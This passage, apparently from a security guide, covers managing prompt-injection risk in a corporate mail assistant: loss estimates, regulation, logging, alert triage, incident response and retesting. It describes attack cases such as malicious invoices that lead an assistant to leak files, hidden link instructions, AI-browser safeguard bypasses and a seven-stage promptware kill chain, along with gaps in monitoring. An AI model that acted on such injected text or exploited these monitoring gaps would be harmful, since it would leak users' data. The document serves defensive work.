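The detector saves $100,000 by halving the attackers' success rate, while the narrower permissions save $196,000 by cutting the loss by 98%. A detector that stopped 98% of the campaigns would save just as much, so this doesn't prove that limiting damage is always the better investment. But a team has better grounds for expecting a 98% cut from permissions, because attackers can't get around them by rewording the invoice.

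A control's value also depends on which controls the company already has. Once the permissions are in place, the same detector saves only $2,000 a year, which probably wouldn't pay for the time staff spend on its false alarms.

Narrower permissions can also slow employees down. If each employee loses five minutes a week, 1,000 employees lose 4,000 hours over 48 working weeks. At $50 an hour, that comes to $200,000, slightly more than the permissions save. The team would then do better to restrict only the most sensitive files, so that fewer people are affected.

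### Where the estimate breaks down

The expected loss of $200,000 a year is an average, and no single year's loss will equal it. On these assumptions, the company loses nothing in about 67% of years, $500,000 in 27%, and $1 million or more in the remaining 6%. A manager who sets aside $200,000 a year would not have enough to cover a theft in the first two years.

The inputs are also very uncertain. If only one is wrong by a factor of four, the expected loss could be from $50,000 to $800,000. If all three are wrong by that much in the same direction, it could be as low as about $3,000 or as high as $12.8 million. The comparison between the two controls is more reliable than the totals because the number of campaigns multiplies every row of the table equally. Whether either control is worth its price still depends on that number.

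Successful attacks may also cluster, as they can in a mass mailing, because attackers copy methods that work. If all 20 campaigns succeeded in one year out of 50 and none succeeded in the other 49, the expected loss would still be $200,000 a year, but the company would lose $10 million in that one year.

Rare large losses are the hardest to judge. Suppose one theft in 100 exposes the plans for a merger and costs $50 million, while the rest cost $500,000 each. The average cost of a theft is then $995,000, and the expected annual loss nearly doubles to $398,000. The company could expect such a theft about once in 250 years, so it couldn't check the "one in 100" estimate against its own history or with any test it could afford. It makes more sense to ask whether the company could survive losing $50 million. If it couldn't, the team should keep the merger plans where the assistant can't open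 them, whatever the expected loss.

A first year with no detected thefts provides little reassurance. Even if campaigns succeeded 10% of the time instead of 2%, about one year in eight would pass without a theft. Some thefts would also go unnoticed.

### What incident counts show

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often real attackers try prompt injection. The best-known attempt to compare expert opinion with recorded incidents is OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, published in August 2026. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third edition in a row. It would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone.

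According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti, OWASP based three-quarters of the final ranking on a vote by practitioners and one-quarter on incident data. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them.

OWASP attributes the gap to defensive work: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." If so, the public count understates the risk. This explanation is plausible, but the count would also be low if few attackers were trying or if victims rarely noticed. Some injections may also be recorded under the harm they caused, such as disclosure of sensitive information. Invicti concludes that low counts mean the defences are working, which goes further than the data can support.

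A public vulnerability database also contains what people chose to report, rather than every attack. A company that loses a file to a malicious invoice may report nothing. The mail assistant's team therefore can't use OWASP's data to derive its figure of 20 campaigns a year, or to conclude that the true number is close to zero.

OWASP's incident data is more useful for deciding what to protect. Excessive agency, giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement (2026), Bargury says expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk, and that companies should start by limiting what a fooled agent can reach. His company sells security for agents, but his advice is consistent with the arithmetic above.

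By contrast, practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, while it ranked near the top in the incident data. This matters for the redesigned assistant because false summaries are one of the main risks left, and a model can produce them without any attacker. The owner should count both attacks and the model's own errors when deciding whether employees can rely on the summaries.

Better records would help but might not be enough. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unmitigated?* that AI systems are changing too quickly for past incidents to be a sufficient guide to future harm, and they relied instead on a survey of 272 experts. Because experts can all be wrong in the same way, the team should give its estimate as a range and say who supplied it.

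### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Some laws set duties on the assumption that a vendor can close a flaw. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must place products on the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", on the basis of a risk assessment and where the requirement applies. The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively under practical conditions.

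Read literally, that describes any mail assistant that passes strangers' emails to a language model, since its maker knows about the flaw before writing any code. Nobody could then lawfully sell one. A narrower reading fits the rest of the act better, because manufacturers must also limit the ways into a product and reduce the impact of incidents, duties that take successful attacks into account. Under that reading, the missing approval step would be a known exploitable vulnerability, while the model's susceptibility would be a risk to assess and reduce. The requirement doesn't apply yet, so no court has had to choose between the two readings.

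The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A final report is due within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. An approval step would count as a mitigating measure, so this deadline can apply without a complete fix.

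It is less clear what a manufacturer should report when a second malicious email succeeds. If the vulnerability is the model's general susceptibility, the second email exploits a flaw the manufacturer has already reported. If the vulnerability is the missing control, an email that gets data out by a new route reveals a new vulnerability. Filing one report for each route would match how CVE identifiers work and give the authorities something to follow up.

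The act also doesn't cover an assistant that a company builds only for its own staff, because the company isn't selling a product. It likely covers software that employees install, along with the servers the software's maker designed for it, but a service that runs entirely on the web generally falls under other rules.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is more explicit about residual risk. Most of its security duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The recruiter's CV screener is one, because the act lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, but a mail assistant normally wouldn't be. Providers of high-risk systems must reduce the risks until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable".

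High-risk systems must also resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The act's examples of attacks on AI include inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. A hidden instruction in a CV fits that description, though the act doesn't name prompt injection. The act sets no acceptable success rate for attacks, so a provider whose screener approves 1% of doctored CVs can't tell from the text whether it has done enough.

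These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for recruitment systems. Providers should check which date is in force before relying on the later one.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This clearly includes protecting the model from theft. It is less clear whether the model must also resist injected instructions, so a company that buys a mail assistant shouldn't count on it.

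### US federal deadlines

On 10 June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix their most dangerous vulnerabilities faster and allowed them to defer low-risk ones. The order, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, sets deadlines according to four factors: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Smith (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that is at the most serious level on all four factors. Agencies must start meeting the deadlines by 7 December 2026.

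The directive's factors fit conventional software better than the mail assistant. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, a flaw counts as known to be exploited if its CVE identifier is in CISA's catalogue. EchoLeak has an identifier, so CISA could list it if attackers used it. A model's general susceptibility to prompt injection has no identifier, so it couldn't meet this condition even after attackers used it to steal data. The directive binds contractors only if their contracts require it.

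Cloud providers that serve the government have more detailed rules that handle unfixable flaws better. FedRAMP (2026), which certifies cloud services for federal use, has made its new vulnerability rules mandatory from 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) covers more than the kinds of flaws that get a CVE. It defines remediation as eliminating a vulnerability and mitigation as reducing its risk. Providers that can't remediate a vulnerability, or can't fully mitigate it, are to keep reducing the risk in stages.

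Suppose a provider runs the mail assistant for several agencies, and an attacker could seriously disrupt more than one of them. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) rates that impact as 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. The flaw also counts as reachable from the internet, even if the assistant has no public address, because a stranger's email can trigger it. A provider in FedRAMP's second-strictest class should lower the impact within four days. The provider can't retrain the model that quickly, but it could switch off mail to outside addresses.

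One of FedRAMP's rules could mislead a provider. A flaw no longer counts as reachable from the internet once the provider filters out the inputs that trigger it. This makes sense when the filter can recognise all of those inputs, but an injection detector always misses some. A provider that installed one and then claimed the longer deadline would be overstating its protection.

Under FedRAMP's rules, a provider must classify a vulnerability as an "accepted vulnerability" if it hasn't fully mitigated or remediated the flaw within 192 days of evaluating it, or doesn't expect to. FedRAMP counts a flaw as fully mitigated when the remaining risk is negligible, even though the flaw still exists. A mail sorter that can only choose between five harmless folders would therefore avoid this label, but a general mail assistant probably wouldn't.

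The provider has to explain why it has accepted the vulnerability and report its likely impact, whether attackers can reach it and whether they are likely to exploit it. The required fields don't include a named owner, a measured success rate or an expiry date. FedRAMP says agencies generally need to review an accepted vulnerability only when the provider adds it or when their own use changes. That is too seldom for prompt injection, because a new model can change the risk even when the agency's use stays the same. An agency can fill the gap by keeping its own acceptance record.

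### The ETSI baseline

The NCSC's advice on prompt injection follows a voluntary standard from the European standards body ETSI, TS 104 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. ETSI has since issued a version as a full European standard, EN 304 223. The baseline suits prompt injection better than the patch deadlines do, because it covers threats that developers can't resolve. Developers must tell the organisations that operate the system about any such threat they identify, and those organisations must tell the users. Developers also need plans for reducing risk when they can't provide an update, and should test a major update as if it were a new model.

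For the mail assistant, the model's developer would have to tell the vendor and the employer how the model can still fail. The employer would then tell its staff that a stranger's email can distort a summary. But the baseline sets no deadline and no acceptable success rate for attacks, so a company could follow it and still run an assistant that forwards files to strangers in one test out of ten. The baseline is most useful as a checklist for the people who write the acceptance record.

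### Who bears the risk

The model's developer, the assistant's vendor and the employer each control part of the mail assistant. Saeri and colleagues describe a similar division of control, in which a hospital uses an image model to diagnose skin cancer and a shop uses the same model to check returned goods. The hospital and the shop control how they use the model but not how the developer trained it.

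Ideally, the party that controls a risk would be responsible for it, but the losses fall on someone else. If the salary spreadsheet leaks, the employer has to deal with the consequences and may recover only part of the cost under its contract with the vendor. The developer loses little unless customers leave, so it has less reason to reduce the risk than the employer would like.

The employer also can't rely on companies to volunteer the information it needs. Saeri and colleagues examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies and estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledge no AI risks. Companies whose role the experts judged most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to mention it. Companies may manage risks that they never discuss in public, but a buyer should still use the contract to require the information it needs. The employer could require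 notice before the vendor changes the model, test results for each scenario, and prompt warning of attacks on other customers.

Some of the risk from the assistant falls on people who never agreed to it, such as employees whose salaries leak or a job candidate who loses an interview to someone who hid text in their CV. The $500,000 in the example covers the company's loss and may leave out most of theirs. An owner can accept a loss to the company's budget but has much less right to accept harm to other people. The record should list who else could be harmed, and the owner should hold those risks to a stricter limit.

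### When not to deploy

David C says that a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. The mail assistant as first described, with all three elements of the lethal trifecta, is such a system. No measured success rate would make it acceptable in a company that couldn't survive losing its most sensitive files, because the rate can change with the next attacker or model.

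The company should also refuse if nobody with the authority to switch the assistant off will sign the record, or if the vendor doesn't allow testing. Without testing, the record would have no measured rate, and the owner would be accepting an unknown risk. A poor return is an equally good reason to refuse. If the assistant saves $150,000 a year in staff time but adds $200,000 in expected losses, the company is better off without it, even if it could easily afford a theft.

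Systems whose only output is a judgement need a different test, since they may have no permissions that can be taken away. A model that reads security logs shouldn't be the only source of alarms, because an attacker may be able to stop it from raising them. It can still be useful alongside conventional rules that raise their own alarms, because then the worst it can do is fail to add one. The CV screener is harder to use safely. A recruiter could use it to decide which CVs to read first, as long as someone reads them all, but that loses most of the time the screener was supposed to save.

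The company can refuse one use of the product and keep the rest. NIST counts disabling a capability as a form of risk avoidance. The company could keep the assistant's summaries and its search of the employee's own files, but run them in separate sessions so that a stranger's email never reaches the search. The employee would then send any mail themselves.

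## Monitoring, responding and testing again

Once the owner signs the acceptance record, the mail assistant goes into use with a known flaw. The team has to keep the ticket open, watch for attacks, respond when one succeeds, and repeat its tests when something relevant changes. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, points out that traditional incident response relies on finding evidence in familiar places such as system logs, which may not show what text misled the assistant.

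### What to log

David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output, its tool use and its calls to other software. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), written by an industry group, has a longer list of fields. Adapted to the mail assistant, each record would contain:

- the time, the employee and a session number that links related events
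- the model's version and its standing instructions
- everything the model received, including each email and file
- the model's complete output
- every tool call, with its recipient or file name, and whether it succeeded, failed or met a refusal from the code
- every approval or refusal by the employee

The team needs the original output because the model may not produce it again.

Logs need to include the full text that reached the model, because the employee's request may look innocent. Microsoft's *Detecting and analyzing prompt abuse in AI tools* (2026) describes a finance analyst who opens a link to a news article and asks an AI tool to summarise it. The end of the link contains a hidden instruction to make the summary negative. Browsers don't send that part of a link to the website, so the site's logs show an ordinary visit. But the tool copies the whole link into the prompt, and the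 model writes a slanted summary. The company would need a log of the complete prompt to find out why. In Microsoft's example, the company hadn't approved the tool and might have had no logs from it, so Microsoft's procedure starts with finding out which AI tools staff use.

Storing the log costs little, because 50,000 messages a day at 10 kilobytes each take up only half a gigabyte. Privacy is the harder problem, because the log will contain much of the company's mail. The team should limit who can read the log, set a date for deleting old records, and make sure the assistant can neither read nor change the log. If analysts use a language model to search it, the attacker's text could mislead that model too, so the model should have no tools that can do harm.

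If a company rents its assistant, the vendor may hold most of these records. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects organisations that deploy agents to monitor them and, where appropriate, keep logs for investigations. The company's contract should therefore give it access to the vendor's records.

### Normal behaviour and early signs of an attack

To recognise unusual behaviour, the team has to know what the assistant normally does. The team can spend two weeks recording which actions follow each kind of request. "Summarise today's mail" should lead the assistant to read messages, but never to open a spreadsheet or send anything. The *Agentic AI addendum* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency gives a similar example, in which an agent isn't allowed to delete emails and staff should monitor it closely to make sure it doesn't.

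Some actions are suspicious even if they happen only once. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber agencies from five countries issued jointly, warns that a phishing email could persuade an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Such an agent has no reason to download programs, so even one attempt deserves investigation.

David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so failed calls to tools or other software may be an early sign of one. For example, an attacker who doesn't know the company's rules might send 15 versions of an invoice to different employees. Some versions make the assistant ask for a file that doesn't exist, and others make it try an address that the code blocks. Each employee's log shows one failure, which could easily be a typing error. The team can see the pattern only when it groups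 failures across all 1,000 employees by sender, destination and file name.

An attacker who has practised on a private copy of a commercial assistant may succeed at the first attempt, so a day without failed calls is weak evidence that nobody is attacking.

### Why the team can't read every alert

As calculated earlier, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of outside mail raises about 500 false alerts a day. If the company faces 20 attack campaigns a year of 15 messages each, it receives 300 attack messages a year, or about 0.8 a day.

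If the detector catches 90% of 300 malicious messages a year, it raises 270 genuine alerts and 182,500 false ones, or nearly 680 false alerts for each genuine one. At three minutes per alert, reading them all would take 25 hours a day. For half of the alerts to be genuine, the detector could flag only about one in 68,000 harmless messages.

Real attacks would also arrive in bursts. If each campaign lasts a day, about 345 days of the year would have no attacks, and analysts would typically dismiss thousands of false alerts between campaigns.

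### Ranking alerts by what the assistant tried to do

The team can keep the workload manageable by ranking alerts mainly by the action the assistant attempted, rather than by how suspicious a message looks. Suppose the assistants attempt 10,000 actions a day, and the code blocks 20 because they don't match what the employee asked for. An analyst can review all 20 in an hour. If one attack message in ten makes the model attempt something forbidden, about 30 of the blocked actions each year come from real attacks. That is about 240 harmless cases for each real one, but the team has time to review them all, and each real one shows that an attacker succeeded in manipulating the model.

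| What the assistant did | Response |
|---|---|
| Sent data to an address the employee didn't choose | Stop the assistant and call the person on duty |
| Tried to, but the code refused | An analyst reads the record that day |
| Met several refusals involving one sender or address | An analyst reads them together and searches every mailbox |
| Read a suspicious message but attempted nothing unusual | The team counts the alert and reads a weekly sample |

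Zenity's *AI Incident Response*, a guide from a security vendor, also bases severity on actual impact and continuing access. It treats a blocked injection as a successful detection, an unauthorised action that went through as an incident, and confirmed data theft as a breach.

This approach also catches attacks that the text detector misses. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that classifiers of incoming text don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because the task becomes as hard as recognising a lie. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack that looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and worked half the time in testing. OpenAI therefore also checks actions, using a system called Safe Url. It is designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, and then either asks the user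 before sending it or blocks the transmission.

The marked dummy spreadsheet from the team's tests can also serve as a decoy in real mailboxes. No employee needs the file, so if an assistant opens it or sends the marker, the resulting alert will rarely be a false alarm. But the decoy detects only attackers who target that file.

Ranking by action misses false summaries, and if the team read 20 summaries a week, it would almost never find one of 300 attack messages among 18 million. Employees are more likely to notice when a summary doesn't match the email, so the team should give them an easy way to report it.

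### How OpenAI repeatedly tests and retrains its browser agent

The employer can monitor its assistant, but only the model's developer can retrain the model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a repeating process for Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent:

1. **Find failures.** An automated attacker searches for injections that make the agent do something harmful. It learns from its own successes and failures and can test each idea on a simulation of the agent.
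2. **Retrain the model.** OpenAI trains the agent against this attacker, giving priority to attacks that currently work.
3. **Revise the safeguards.** Engineers study how each attack succeeded and improve the monitoring, the model's safety instructions and the surrounding software.
4. **Learn from real attacks.** OpenAI watches for techniques that outsiders are using, imitates them and feeds them back into the process.

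The automated attacker found harmful sequences of tens or hundreds of steps, including the email that made the agent send a resignation letter. Some of its strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. It has an advantage over criminals because it can read the agent's private reasoning. By December 2025, OpenAI had given all Atlas users a model trained against the new attacks.

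OpenAI's post doesn't give attack success rates before and after the update, the number of attacks found, or the effect on ordinary tasks. Readers therefore can't tell whether the update stopped most of the new attacks or only a few. OpenAI has since published attack success rates for newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but these don't show how much the December update helped Atlas.

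Outsiders have continued to find weaknesses. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm LayerX got past the safeguards of several AI browsers, including Atlas. LayerX notified the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026, according to *ChatGPT、Anthropic等六款AI浏览器被曝安全漏洞，用户面临隐私泄露风险* (文少, 2026). OpenAI fixed Atlas, and Perplexity closed the report without acting. Anthropic tried to fix its Chrome extension, but LayerX tested the fix and found it didn't solve the problem. LayerX may have notified some vendors before the December update, so its findings aren't good evidence that the update failed. In August, *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину?* (Antipov, 2026) reported that a hidden command in Hebrew had got past the defences of Atlas and other AI browsers.

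Google follows a similar process for the Gemini assistant in its office software. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says a company can't solve indirect injection once and move on. According to daily.dev's summary of that post, which has the same title, Google expands newly discovered attacks into artificial training data with a tool that increased data generation by 75%. That figure measures only data production, so the model's resistance may have improved by much more or much less.

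### When an injection succeeds

The team should decide in advance who may switch the assistant off. The Coalition for Secure AI makes the incident commander accountable for taking a model offline. The person on duty needs permission to act without first contacting the head of operations, because a malicious invoice could arrive overnight.

The Coalition for Secure AI advises investigators to copy the evidence before they contain the attack, whereas Microsoft recommends stopping the harm first and investigating in parallel. The mail assistant's team can largely avoid this conflict because switching off the tools stops the harm and leaves the logs and memory intact.

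1. **Stop the agent.** Switch off sending, sharing and deleting for all 1,000 employees, since the same invoice may be in other mailboxes. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests disabling tools or making them read-only.
2. **Copy the evidence.** Save the logs, the stored memory, the settings and the original email.
3. **Revoke credentials.** Cancel the access keys that connect the assistant to mail and files, and issue new ones. Replace any passwords that appeared in text the attacker may have obtained, because they will still work after the assistant stops.
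4. **Clear stored memory.** Delete any notes the assistant saved after reading the invoice. Remove the invoice from every mailbox and search index too, or the assistant may retrieve it again.
5. **Trace the assistant's actions.** Begin with the first time any employee's assistant read the invoice, which may be weeks before the alert. List every file it opened and every message, note or invitation it created.
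6. **Repair the software.** Close the route the data took, then send the forbidden request directly to the code and check that it refuses.
7. **Add the case to the tests.** Keep the original invoice and several versions that differ in wording, sender and goal.

If the assistant sent messages to colleagues, the team also has to trace what the colleagues' assistants did with them. The team should involve a lawyer early, because leaked salaries are personal data and breach-notification laws may set short deadlines.

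The team can restore functions one at a time, starting with summaries, and monitor them more closely than usual. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a review within one to two weeks of resolving the incident. The review should cover why the attack succeeded and why the team didn't notice it sooner.

### Where an attack can still be interrupted

A successful injection can start a longer attack. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) uses "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware, and divides such attacks into seven stages. The table applies these stages to the original mail assistant.

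| Stage | What happens | How to interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| **Initial access** | The assistant reads the malicious invoice | Filter or isolate outside mail |
| **Privilege escalation** | The text persuades the model to do something it normally refuses | Train the model to resist |
| **Reconnaissance** | The model looks for useful files and tools | Restrict searches and flag unusual ones |
| **Persistence** | The instruction stays in memory or in a stored email | Require approval for new memories, and remove the email |
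| **Command and control** | The assistant keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | Block web requests |
| **Lateral movement** | The assistant passes the instruction to colleagues' assistants | Hold outgoing mail that copies suspicious incoming text |
| **Action on objective** | The salary spreadsheet leaves the company | Restrict recipients and attachments |

Attackers can skip or combine stages. The attack in the invoice needs no privilege escalation if the model would normally forward a file when asked. Command and control, however, requires both persistence and access to untrusted content from the internet. An attacker can't use it to keep sending new instructions to an assistant that keeps no memory between sessions and can't fetch web pages.

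Brodt and colleagues examined 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, and at least 21 covered four or more stages. None of the three cases from 2023 did, compared with seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 from 2025 onwards. The increase is plausible, since agents gained tools and memory in those years. But Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers, who have good reason to look for more elaborate attacks. The counts therefore don't show how often criminals carry out such attacks.

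The defences they reviewed mostly address the early stages of the chain. They found only three against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none specifically against reconnaissance. A team that assumes some injections will succeed should pay more attention to these three stages than researchers have so far.

Monitoring helps more against slow attacks than fast ones. The assistant could read the invoice and send the spreadsheet within seconds, long before an analyst opens an alert, so only a rule in the code can stop that theft. The team has hours or days to respond to an attack that waits in memory or spreads between mailboxes, so a good alert can prevent most of the damage.

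### When to test again

The acceptance record already names events that reopen the decision, and each kind of change calls for a different test:

| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | The full set of attacks, with and without safeguards, and a set of ordinary tasks |
| New tool or permission | Every route from outside text to the new action |
| New data source, such as shared calendars | Whether the software labels its text as untrusted and the detector scans it |
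| New instructions, detector or access rule | Known attacks, new variants and ordinary tasks |
| An incident or a newly published attack | Several versions of that attack against the complete assistant |

Brodt and colleagues judge that input filters and adversarial training need updating as attackers invent new methods, while access rules and separate models for reading and planning need updating when developers add features. A newly published attack should therefore prompt a test of the detector, even if nobody has changed the assistant. Adding a calendar tool should prompt a review of the access rules, even if there are no new attacks.

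Controls in ordinary code also need testing when someone publishes a way around them. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers had used pop-ups to bypass ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and reach a user's entire chat history. OpenAI patched the flaw. A company that relied on Lockdown Mode should have checked the fix and searched its own logs for signs of the bypass.

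Vendors sometimes change a hosted model without telling customers. To detect such changes, the team can run the same 300 old attacks every night in a test mailbox. If three normally succeed and one night 12 do, the increase is very unlikely to be chance, and the team should ask the vendor what changed. An unchanged result is less informative because the test covers only old attacks.

### Measures to replace time-to-patch

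Security managers often judge a programme by how quickly it patches vulnerabilities. That still makes sense for the bugs in code, such as the missing approval step. For the model's susceptibility to injection, the team needs other measures, and each can give a false impression:

| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Time from the first harmful action to stopping the assistant | Leaves out attacks that nobody notices |
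| Share of test scenarios in which an attack succeeds | Falls as the attacks become outdated |
| Share of planted attacks that staff detect | Rises if the testers plant easy ones |
| Share of dangerous permissions that code restricts | Counts a trivial permission the same as a critical one |
| Time from a change to a completed retest | Rewards quick, shallow tests |
| False alerts per day | Falls if someone makes the detector less sensitive |

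Suppose the team stops five attacks after ten minutes each but never notices another that runs for three weeks. It will report an average duration of ten minutes, though the true average is about three and a half days. The team should therefore measure each attack from the first harmful action, even when it discovers the attack much later, and report the longest case alongside the average.

Real incidents will also be too rare to show a reliable trend. On the earlier estimate, the company can expect only two successful attacks in five years. The team can get more data by planting harmless attacks without warning the analysts. If the analysts detect 18 out of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, so a drop to 16 the following year would not show that they had got worse.

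The number of blocked attacks is a poor measure of success. It rises when the defences improve, but also when attackers send more messages or the detector wrongly flags more harmless mail. Two more useful measures are the number of test scenarios in which data left the company and the number of those in which someone noticed.
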